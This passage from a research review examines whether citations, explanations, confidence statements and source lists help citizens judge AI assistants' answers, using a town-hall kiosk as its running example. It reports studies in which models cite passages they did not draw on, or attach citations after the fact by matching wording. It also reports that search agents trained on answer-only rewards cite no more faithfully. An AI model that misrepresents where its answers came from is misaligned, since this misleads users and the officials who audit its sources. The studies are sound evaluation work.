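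A question about a parking permit needs one or two searches, so the figures near 80% are probably the better guide to what to expect from a kiosk. The scoring was also strict. A citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it, and a fact the judge was unsure about counted as unsupported. The leading models in the test now have newer versions.

Other audits report quite different figures, largely because they count different things. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) split the summaries that Google shows above its search results into 98,020 individual claims and compared each claim with all the pages its summary cited. About 89% of the claims were consistent with those pages, 7% appeared on none of them, and 2.7% contradicted a cited page. Some of the missing support may have been on pages of user comments and posts that the audit didn't collect, but even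 on the most generous assumption, about 5% of the claims would still have been inconsistent.

That audit counted a claim as supported if any source in the list backed it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* also checked the citation directly after each claim, which supported only 30% to 46% of claims. Many of the others were supported by a different link in the answer or by a page the assistant had found but never cited. About 15% to 20% were not supported by anything the assistant had found, and these claims also scored lowest for accuracy. So a reader who finds no support at the nearest link has reason to doubt the answer, but shouldn't conclude that it is false.

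A source that supports only part of the answer is probably the more common problem at a kiosk. Suppose the assistant tells the woman that she can get the permit at half price, that the car must be registered to her address, and that the permit arrives within five days. The council's page confirms the first two points but doesn't mention delivery. After finding those two, she may well assume that the page confirms the third.

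### Pages that the model did not use

A cited page can support an answer that the model did not take from it. The substitution test by Abbas, Zia and Windridge showed this for facts that a model had learned in training, for which it usually gave a citation anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for a related problem, in which a model writes its answer first and then cites whichever passage resembles it.

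Khan and Bhuyan gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a question and five passages, and told it to end each sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences, pasted them onto the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited, and asked again. The original source was still in the prompt, so a model that cites by meaning should have cited it again. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. After they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

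To measure how much of this the planted words caused, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same passage without them. In the main test that rate is zero by design. The model always picked its most probable token, so the same prompt always produced the same answer, and the researchers chose a passage that this answer didn't cite. The control matters more in another version of the test, where they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited this passage every time, because that was how the researchers had selected it. With them, it cited the passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, so this high rate doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations.

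In the main test, the citation followed the planted words in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, although the lowest is closer to one in eleven.

The result shows how often a citation follows wording. It doesn't show that one citation in seven was wrong before anyone altered the passages, and the original citation of the Ledger article may have been sound. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it could simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

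Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to give correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They compared a Qwen model with three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which developers had built from it by rewarding right answers. None of the three cited more faithfully than the original. Two were statistically indistinguishable from it on every set of questions, and R-Search was 3 percentage points worse on the web-based set. The test would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. They explain the result by noting that the reward depends only on the answer, so a wrong citation doesn't reduce it. All four models were small, and they worked from fixed passages instead of searching for themselves. Still, a council shouldn't take a supplier's high score for correct answers as evidence that the citations are faithful.

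van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied activations from one run into the other, one part of the network at a time. After each copy, they measured how far the model had moved towards writing the opening bracket of a citation instead of a full stop.

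Many parts of the network helped determine whether the model cited a document, and no single part was enough to produce a citation. One important early step matched the name "Uganda" in the document with the same name in the question. The model's internal representation of the answer, as it wrote the answer, was not among the strongest influences. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the relevant parts by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, while the correctness of its answers hardly changed. They suggest that the process that determines whether a model cites may run alongside the one that writes the answer. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't trace how the model produced the answer, but it fits the cartoon example, where shared words were enough to produce a citation.

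Like an unfaithful reason, an unfaithful citation matters more to the council than to the citizen at the kiosk. Suppose the fee table and an old news item both give the fee as £40, and the model takes the figure from the news item but cites the table. When the fee rises to £45, an officer follows the citation and corrects the table, but the kiosk still quotes £40 from the news item.

### Pages that do not deserve trust

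A fully accurate citation can still lead to a bad page. Einarsson and colleagues measured how often this happened on Evrópuvefur, the Icelandic EU service. They collected their results before the service's relaunch, as the country prepared for a referendum on 29 August 2026 about resuming membership talks. The University of Iceland runs the service, and the state funds it but doesn't control what it publishes.

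They drew up 287 questions from the public debate and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice. In one mode, the assistant used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to draw on about 670 articles from the service's archive, written by experts and approved by editors. In the other, it searched the open web. Five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They scored each answer on seven criteria, including accuracy and readable Icelandic, and separately flagged any source they considered unfit.

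The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they read (35%). They flagged web sources 110 times, 87 times as untrustworthy and 23 times as irrelevant. In their comments, they objected most often to partisan outlets, opinion pieces, and second-hand reports where the original document was available. The flags covered about a tenth of all the sources in those answers, so most flagged answers also had sources that nobody flagged.

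Readers could tell little from the writing about whether an answer had a flagged source. Web answers with a flagged source were not significantly worse than the others at answering the question, staying on topic, reading well or avoiding invented facts. Reviewers were less willing to publish them (47% against 81%), but they had just examined the sources, which most citizens will not have done.

These flags are individual opinions. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, and Einarsson and colleagues concede that EU experts may have their own views on membership. A referendum also attracts far more partisan writing than parking permits do. A town hall kiosk that searched the web would be more likely to pick up an old forum post or another town's rules than partisan writing.

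AI-written web pages also make answers harder to check. *RAG Collapse* (2026) estimates that 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 were AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get AI systems to cite them, reports another audit that put the share at about 16%, so the estimate seems to depend on the questions and the detection software. An AI-written page may be accurate, but if it repeats another model's mistake, a reader who sees two sources agree may take the repeated error for independent confirmation.

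People can also plant false information. Einarsson and colleagues describe how a journalist posted an invented claim on a personal web page, and mainstream assistants repeated it as fact within a day.

### A curated archive or the open web

The archive avoided most of these problems, but its articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and often didn't cover the current debate. The results for the two modes were:

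| | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Of those, factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| Of those, publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The last row isn't a fair comparison. Reviewers could flag archive articles only as out of date, because editors had already vetted them, and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the difference in coverage is much clearer. When an archive answer failed to address the question, the model had usually written that the archive didn't contain enough information.

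Einarsson and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between coverage and trust. The archive gave sound answers to about half the questions, while the web gave answers to nearly all of them, some with sources that an expert wouldn't accept. For a public service, admitting that the sources don't cover a question is much better than giving a poorly sourced answer, because the citizen then knows that she still has to ask someone. But a kiosk that can't answer half her questions is of little use to her. The remedy is to extend the archive and keep it current, which takes staff and money for as long as the service runs. A council has an easier task than Evrópuvefur, since most questions at its kiosk will concern rules it wrote itself.

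An operator who wants to control which sources a model cites has to restrict the web search itself, because telling the model to prefer good sites doesn't ensure that it cites them. Evrópuvefur's instructions had a long list of preferred sites, including those of EU institutions, Icelandic ministries and established news organisations. When Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions with and without the list, it raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. Sites that aren't on the list may also be good.

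Minor technical choices may matter as much as the instructions. In the main study, the web mode never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the experiment with the list, RÚV received 50 citations in each version. The model, questions and search tool were the same, but the researchers had collected the citations in a different format and run the questions a few days apart. An operator who has checked an assistant's sources would therefore need to check them again after any change to the system.

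### Who chooses the sources?

As Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge, a public body that limits its assistant to approved sources acts as an editor. The list of sources gives power to whoever maintains it and is in tension with open access to information, and people disagree about what makes a source trustworthy.

The objection is weak for the price of a parking permit, because the council sets the price and its page is the authoritative source. It is stronger when the council is a party to the matter. Suppose the parking office refuses the woman's application and she asks the kiosk how to challenge the decision. An assistant limited to council pages might direct her to the council's own complaints form and never mention the ombudsman or a charity that helps people appeal. The choice of sources would then favour the council, even though every source was official and accurate.

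Even with open web search, someone still selects the sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results in ChatGPT and Grok and were absent from Claude's. A council that buys an assistant with web search accepts a selection like this from its supplier, probably without having seen it. If the council used its own list of approved sources, it could at least publish the list, and councillors, charities and residents could challenge it.

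Einarsson and colleagues discuss two gentler options. An independent body could label sources for reliability, or users could choose which kinds of site the assistant may search. No one has yet tested either option with users of the service. Choosing kinds of site is a lot of work for someone who came in to find out about parking.

### Sources opened and unopened

Many people never open a source, but its presence can still affect them. Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people online in March 2024. Each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five, depending on the group. Each citation was a small number that revealed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got random links taken from other people's questions.

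Citations raised trust by an estimated 0.39 points, but making them random lowered it by 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13 points over an answer with no citations. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust. The 0.13-point gain is weak evidence for this, since each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

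There is better evidence that having citations raises trust. Participants hovered over a citation in fewer than 10% of the answers that had one, so most of the extra trust must have come from people who had seen only a number in brackets. Answers with five citations were not trusted significantly more than answers with one. A kiosk would probably show a page title next to the council's crest, which could well reassure people more than a number.

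A citizen who doesn't open the sources learns very little about the answer from a list of them. She may learn which office to ask, if the titles are clear. A longer list doesn't mean the answer is better supported. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, OpenAI's models produced the most citations, but the pages they cited supported their sentences less often than the pages cited by the best Anthropic models did.

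A reader who opens the source can see whether the link works, who publishes the page, whether the rule is there, and sometimes when the council last updated it. If the council's current page sets out both conditions for the reduction, she has the rule from the council itself and no longer depends on the model for it. She still can't tell whether the model used that page, or whether the answer left out something the page also omits, such as the hardship fund.

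More detailed sourcing could make checking easier. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that matches each claim in an answer with evidence from the source and marks the claims that have none. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the answers less than with ordinary citations but relied on them just as much, and their feedback suggested that the extra detail cluttered the screen. A simpler option would be for the kiosk to copy the relevant sentence word for word from the council's page and show it under the answer, so the woman could compare the two without opening anything. She would still rely on the council to keep the sentence up to date, and on the software not to cut it off just before an exception.

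## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Suppose the kiosk tells the woman that she qualifies for the half-price permit, and shows a reason and a link to the council's page. The reason and link should help her accept the answer if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. If they make her more likely to accept it in both cases, they have persuaded her without helping her judge whether it is right.

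The easiest way to test an explanation is to have people rate, in a questionnaire, how clear it is or how much they trust it. A comprehension test uses questions that people can get wrong. For example, after reading the kiosk's reason, the woman might have to say whether she would still pay half price if the car were registered at her daughter's address. Her reply would show whether she understood the rule on the screen, but not whether she would notice that it was the wrong rule. To find that out, researchers show people a mixture of right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept.

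### What ratings measure

In *Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations*, Limonad, Fournier and colleagues (2025) asked 128 people to rate explanations of invented tax-refund decisions. In one case the applicant had left out the income statements for March and June, in another an old debt had reduced the refund by $100, and in the third the application was still in progress. Four language models wrote the explanations. Each participant read two and scored 24 statements from 1 to 7. Some statements covered what the study calls fidelity (whether the text was complete, sound and informative about causes), and others how clear and compact it was.

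Three of the models averaged between 4.8 and 5.1 for fidelity, and the fourth, Flan-UL2, averaged 4.0. For clarity and compactness, all four averaged between 4.1 and 4.6. The only clear difference was between the best and worst models on fidelity, so a tax office could use the survey to rule out Flan-UL2 but not to choose among the other three.

Unlike a kiosk visitor, the participants also saw the researchers' correct version beside each explanation and rated the model's text against it. Their scores therefore show how closely a text resembled a good explanation, but not whether a taxpayer without the correct version would have noticed a false one. Participants who trusted language models more also gave much higher scores, so a high score may reflect the reader's trust as much as the quality of the text. This trust accounted for about half of the variation that the other measured factors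 left unexplained.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* had a different group of 128 participants and relied on only two ratings. Participants looked at seven charts of the kind data scientists use to show what drove a computer's prediction about something like an applicant's credit risk. They saw each chart once alone and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. Agreement with "I understand how the model works" was 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale with the explanation, and trust in the prediction was 0.26 points higher.

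Almost all of the extra trust was associated with a stronger feeling of understanding. The paper suggests that people may have understood the charts better, or that a logical-sounding text may have given them an illusion of understanding. The data can't show which is true, because nobody had to answer a question about a chart or pick out a wrong prediction.

Some of the effect may well have been persuasion. The researchers had instructed the model to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. For a chart of a faulty circuit board, it wrote that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This gave participants a reason to trust the chart but didn't help them read it. Their sense of understanding rose more for this chart than for any other, by 0.53 points. A council could probably improve its own ratings in the same way, by printing a high success rate under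 every answer, whether or not the answer was right.

### Explanations and sources compared

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed people AI answers known to be right or wrong. They recruited 308 US adults through an online panel in August 2024. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. With each question, they saw a reply from "Theta", a fictional assistant. The researchers had prepared these replies using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

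Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and the participants didn't know this. Some replies gave only the answer, some added a paragraph of explanation, some added three links, and some added both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
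| Accepted the answer when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Were correct when the answer was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

The last row is 100% minus the row above it, because anyone who rejected a wrong answer had chosen the right one.

An explanation alone raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, which is what an operator should want. The difference between those two effects was statistically significant (p = .002). Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the reduction.

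In the first column, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the questions were chosen to be hard. Kim and colleagues first tried out their questions on 50 people and kept only those that fewer than half answered correctly, so that participants would need the assistant. As a result, the wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one. The figures show how each aid changed people's judgment on hard questions, but they can't be used to predict how often a kiosk would mislead its visitors.

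Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer. Replies with an explanation but no sources scored 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. A council that collected only these ratings could not have told that half of the explanations supported wrong answers.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came without an explanation or sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask the assistant, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. A visitor to a town hall could take such a question to the front desk, where a clerk might catch the mistake, so an explanation that satisfies the visitor could remove a valuable safeguard.

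### When the assistant is usually right

A working kiosk should be right far more than half the time, and this changes which aid serves people best. If a is the share of questions that the assistant answers correctly, the share that its users get right is

a × (users correct when it is right) + (1 − a) × (users correct when it is wrong).

For an assistant that is right 90% of the time and gives explanations without sources, the table above yields 0.9 × 78.2% + 0.1 × 17.2% = 72.1%. The same calculation for the other versions gives:

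| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |
| Assistant right 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Sources alone help users more than an explanation alone when the assistant is right less than about 75% of the time. They help more than sources and an explanation together only when it is right less than about 57% of the time. When the assistant is reliable, users lose most by rejecting right answers, and explanations reduce that loss.

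These figures are only an illustration, because the questions were unusually hard and people might accept more answers from an assistant that had served them well before. Someone who accepted every answer from the 90% assistant would be right 90% of the time, well above the 74.2% in the table. A visitor with no strong opinion about permit rules would presumably come closer to 90% than people whose intuition favoured the wrong answer.

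The calculation also counts every mistake equally. Over 1,000 questions put to the 90% assistant, explanations would lead people to accept 99 more right answers and about five more wrong ones than bare answers would. The woman loses a few minutes if she rejects a right answer and asks at the desk instead, but she may receive a bill for the difference if she accepts a wrong one. A wrong answer about a benefit could make her miss a deadline. For questions like these, five extra mistakes might matter more than 99 saved trips to the desk.

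### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that exposed the error. The reply about Brazil stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

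Contradictions in the explanations helped people reject wrong answers, but about seven in ten people still accepted them. This comparison is weaker than the one between explanations and sources, because the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show how often people would reject a right answer because of a harmless slip in the explanation.

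A kiosk might tell the woman that the permit costs her half price, £40, and mention further down that the full price is £60. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect such conflicts and highlight them. A kiosk would do better to withhold the answer and send her to the desk, because she can't resolve the conflict herself. Neither measure would catch an explanation that is consistent but based on last year's rule.

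### The people who opened the sources

Four of the eight questions each participant answered came with links to sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but didn't open any. The people who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1.

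Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of people who check things. People who opened a link still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Someone who opens a page may not find the relevant line, or may believe a fluent reply over it.

People checked sources far more often when someone was watching. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues held video calls with 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. These participants opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. One was asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer at first but then opened a source and found the error.

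The two groups differed in more than whether a researcher was present. Even so, a council should be careful with user tests in which a member of staff stands beside the visitor, because they will probably overstate how often people check an answer when alone.

### Arguments on both sides

If a reason for an answer makes people too ready to accept it, a reason against it might correct for that. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished high school, expecting them to be able to follow an explanation but usually not to solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

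There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, another also saw the full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw explanations written by a different model. One of these groups got an argument that the answer was correct, and the other got reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not. The last column shows the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call false trust.

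| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The share of wrong answers that people accepted can also be calculated from two other figures in the paper, overall accuracy and the share of right answers they accepted (recall). Because half of the answers were right, the share of wrong answers accepted equals 1 − (2 × accuracy − recall). This gives about 53% for the answer alone, 55% for the trace, 58% for the argument in favour and 47% for both sides. These results differ slightly from the table because the paper's own figures don't match exactly.

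People shown the trace accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones, the same margin as people shown arguments on both sides. The margin was only 6 points for people shown the answer alone. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. These results don't support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that traces, like one-sided arguments, make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided explanations really improve people's ability to tell the difference.

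The false-trust rates also conflict with the claim in the paper's introduction that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust compared with no explanation. The group given no explanation had the highest rate. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the group's limited knowledge, which left its members unable to judge an answer on its own. But kiosk visitors are often in the same position, and in this experiment every kind of explanation was associated with a lower rate.

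The groups were too small to settle most of these differences. The 25 people in each group judged four wrong answers each, for a total of about 100 judgments per group. The gap between 54.2% and 46.9% amounts to about seven judgments, which chance could easily explain (p = .156 in the paper's own test). A standard calculation suggests that detecting a gap of this size 80% of the time would take about 730 judgments per group, and more if each person's judgments tend to be similar.

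Two results in favour of two-sided explanations did reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw only the argument in favour (p = .017), and they made more correct judgments overall than people who saw only the answer (p = .032). The second result is fragile because its p-value is one of 15 in the same analysis, and a plain comparison of the two accuracy rates puts the true difference anywhere from 2.6 points worse to 17 points better. These results suggest that an operator who already shows an argument for the answer should consider adding the argument against it. The experiment does not settle whether that would protect people from wrong answers better than showing no explanation.

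Most participants also found the wrong explanations helpful. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, and the trace only 56.5% of the time. But a different model wrote the argument after seeing the answer, so the argument couldn't have described how DeepSeek R1 got there. The trace was at least part of that process, though such traces can be unfaithful. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they called the trace helpful and 36% when they called it unhelpful, but they judged a smaller share correctly in the first case (56%) than in the second (67%).

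An argument against the answer may be more useful for a parking permit than for an exam problem. In the paper's example, the answer is correct, and the argument against it lists mistakes someone might have made, such as a sign error in the calculation. Few readers could check that. The kiosk could warn the woman that the answer is wrong if her car is registered at another address, which she can check against her own papers. The warning would have to be much shorter than the explanations in the experiment, which allowed up to 250 words for each side.

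Doubt also makes people's judgments less accurate when the assistant is reliable. If it were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in this experiment, they would make the correct judgment 66% of the time with arguments on both sides, 71% with the argument in favour and 72% with the trace. Two-sided explanations would therefore suit the kinds of question that the assistant often gets wrong, if the operator has tested it well enough to know which those are.

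An earlier fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also tested explanations that argue both ways. People who read explanations, one-sided or two-sided, were less confident than people who read retrieved passages, both when they judged correctly and when they judged wrongly. The explanations therefore seem to have made them more hesitant in general. Across the groups that had help, people who judged wrongly still rated their confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

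### Telling people how sure the model is

The kiosk could state how likely an answer is to be right instead of arguing for or against it. An operator can ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage, but this tends to be less accurate than using the probabilities that the model computes. To use these probabilities, the software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of each reply. If "true" gets 0.60 and "false" gets 0.20, with the rest going to other words, the confidence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

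The operator then has to turn the confidence score into words. It might choose "I am not sure" for scores up to 0.5, "I am somewhat sure" up to 0.8, and "I am sure" above that. This wording is reliable only if the scores are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 75% of the answers with a score of 0.75 are right. The operator can check this only on questions whose answers it already knows.

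Without such statements, people judge a model's certainty badly from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. When people read the models' ordinary explanations of multiple-choice answers, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

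The study also found that the models' internal confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates ranked the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, not much better than chance. The models' explanations did not convey the useful information that the models had computed about their own errors.

Longer explanations made the problem slightly worse. A second experiment in the same study varied both the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. People thought an answer was more likely to be right when its explanation was long than when it was short, and least likely when it came with only a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is A". Longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A kiosk that shows long explanations may therefore gain trust just from the amount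 of text.

People gave their lowest estimates of the model's accuracy after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates where the wording had happened to match the model's internal confidence. These estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

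Participants could recognise a doubtful answer, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They followed the model 82% of the time. When they departed from it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

A town hall can offer the next step that those participants lacked. If the kiosk displays "I am not sure about this, please ask at desk 3", the woman knows where to check the answer, whereas "I am not sure" alone leaves her to guess. The models in the study are several generations old and the questions were about academic subjects and trivia, so the exact figures won't apply to a current assistant, but people will probably still need a next step.

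Confidence scores are also unlikely to catch outdated information in an assistant that uses RAG. They may help to catch answers for which the documents are missing or ambiguous, but an answer based on last year's fee table will probably score high, because an out-of-date page can still be clear.

### Warnings and other interventions

The most common protection is a general warning, such as the notice that GOV.UK Chat can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with highlighting uncertain parts of the text and with leaving the answer implicit in the model's advice. Participants answered each question alone, then saw the advice and answered again, which showed whether the advice changed their answers and whether the changes were for the better.

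The interventions reduced overreliance, so people followed wrong advice less often, but they generally did not make people better overall at deciding which advice to follow (appropriate reliance). In some settings, people also grew more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly ignoring it.

This is not surprising for a disclaimer, since the same text appears under every answer. Highlighting could in principle show the woman what to doubt, but only if the marked words are the wrong ones and she can find out what should replace them. The disclaimer is still useful for people who don't know that the machine can be wrong.

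### Who took part

The participants in these studies differ from many of the people who need a town hall kiosk. In the tax-refund survey, 95% had been to university and 93% rated their digital literacy at 5 or more out of 7. The people who rated charts in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* were 32 on average, and 95% used AI at least weekly. The median age in the study by Steyvers and colleagues was 34. These experiments don't show how someone like the 71-year-old woman in the parking example would respond.

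Even guessing the direction of the difference would be risky. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, explanations raised trust more among people with higher degrees and among frequent users of AI, but they raised both trust and perceived understanding more among people who seldom used tools for explaining AI. These results are exploratory and come from a well-educated group. The paper calls for studies of less educated people and for tests of comprehension, error detection and reliance.

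A council could run such a test in its own building. It would choose questions its staff can answer with certainty, plant realistic errors, such as last year's fee, in some of the kiosk's replies, and ask volunteers which replies they would act on. Staff would correct every error for the volunteers before they left. To detect a fall of ten percentage points in how often people accept wrong answers, the council would need nearly 400 judgments of wrong answers for each version of the screen. If each volunteer saw four wrong answers, it would need about 100 people per version, or somewhat more because one person's judgments are not independent.

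## Do explanations help citizens understand government data and trust the government?

A resident may want to know how her town spends its parking revenue. The figures are often public, since many governments publish their spending and statistics on open data portals, where anyone can search and download the original tables. These portals get little use because visitors have to know what the government calls a table and then make sense of thousands of rows. An assistant could find the right table and interpret it for her. If it also explained how it got the figure, the government might seem more open and earn more trust. Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2026) built such an assistant and tested these possible benefits in an experiment with citizens, reported in *Effective use of open data portals for social good*.

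### From database code to plain language

They made a first version for a medium-sized German city, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. It searched for relevant tables, looked up their columns, wrote a query in SQL (the standard language for querying databases), checked the query and ran it. The screen showed these steps along with the SQL code and resulting data.

Eight of the city's civil servants tried it. They found it fast and liked that it understood questions that didn't use the official keywords. But they thought the code and tables made it look like an "expert tool", and asked for the steps in ordinary language. They also wanted more context about the data. A figure for people in work, for instance, means little to a reader who doesn't know whether it includes civil servants and the self-employed. They noticed, too, that the assistant sometimes took numbers from the wrong column.

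The second version used GPT-5 mini and 89 of the 100 most viewed datasets on the Texas state portal. When someone asks a question, such as which state agency spent the most in 2024, the assistant compares it with descriptions of the datasets and lists the five closest. It then inspects the structure of the promising ones and gives a reason for its choice. Next, it writes and runs a query, describes the query in everyday words and shows what the database returned. A short line for each step appears automatically, and the user can click on it for details.

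The software can copy the search terms, the table names and the query's result from its log. But the model writes the reason for choosing a table and the description of the query, and these could describe what the query was supposed to do instead of what it did.

The design follows Burton-Jones and Grange's 2013 theory of effective use. They define effective use as using a system in a way that helps achieve the purpose of using it, and divide it into three levels, each dependent on the one before. "Transparent interaction" means the screen and the device don't hinder the user. "Representational fidelity" means the user gets complete, clear, correct and meaningful information about the subject, here public spending. It does not refer to whether an explanation is faithful to the model. "Informed action" means acting on that information, for example by asking a councillor why a budget has doubled.

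### The trial in Texas

Schelhorn and colleagues recruited 223 Texans online and randomly gave each one of four versions of a chat assistant. About half saw the steps as well as the answers, and the rest saw only the answers. About half had a data catalogue beside the chat, which listed the tables the assistant had found and let people open, sort and filter them.

Everyone had to find which agency spent the most in 2024 and how much it spent, rank the top three spending categories in their own county, and compare the Texas Senate's travel costs in 2023 and 2024. They earned $6 plus $1 for each correct answer, and took 21 minutes on average. Afterwards they rated the information, the openness of the Texas government and their trust in government on scales from 1 to 7.

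| | Catalogue, no steps | Catalogue and steps | Chat only, no steps | Chat only, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 59 | 58 | 51 | 55 |
| Perceived completeness and clarity of the information | 4.46 | 5.03 | 5.39 | 5.47 |
| Share of tasks solved | 51% | 54% | 62% | 62% |
| Perceived government transparency | 4.27 | 4.38 | 4.43 | 4.76 |
| Trust in government | 3.68 | 3.57 | 3.78 | 4.10 |

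The steps raised the rating of the information by 0.57 points beside the catalogue and by 0.08 points in chat alone. Schelhorn and colleagues present a statistically significant effect of explanations on this rating (β = 0.204, p = .035) as a general result, but it describes the effect beside the catalogue. Their analysis uses the catalogue without steps as the baseline and has a separate term for steps combined with chat alone. The size of the effect also matches the 0.57-point difference.

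The interaction between screen and steps was not significant (p = .178), so the trial doesn't establish that steps help more on one screen than on the other. The paper recommends chat with steps, but the trial provides little support for including the steps. A standard calculation puts their effect within chat between a loss of 0.36 points and a gain of 0.52.

The steps made little difference to the share of tasks solved, which is a better test than these ratings. The share went from 51% to 54% with the catalogue and stayed at 62% without it. The groups were small enough that either comparison could have missed a real gain or loss of several percentage points.

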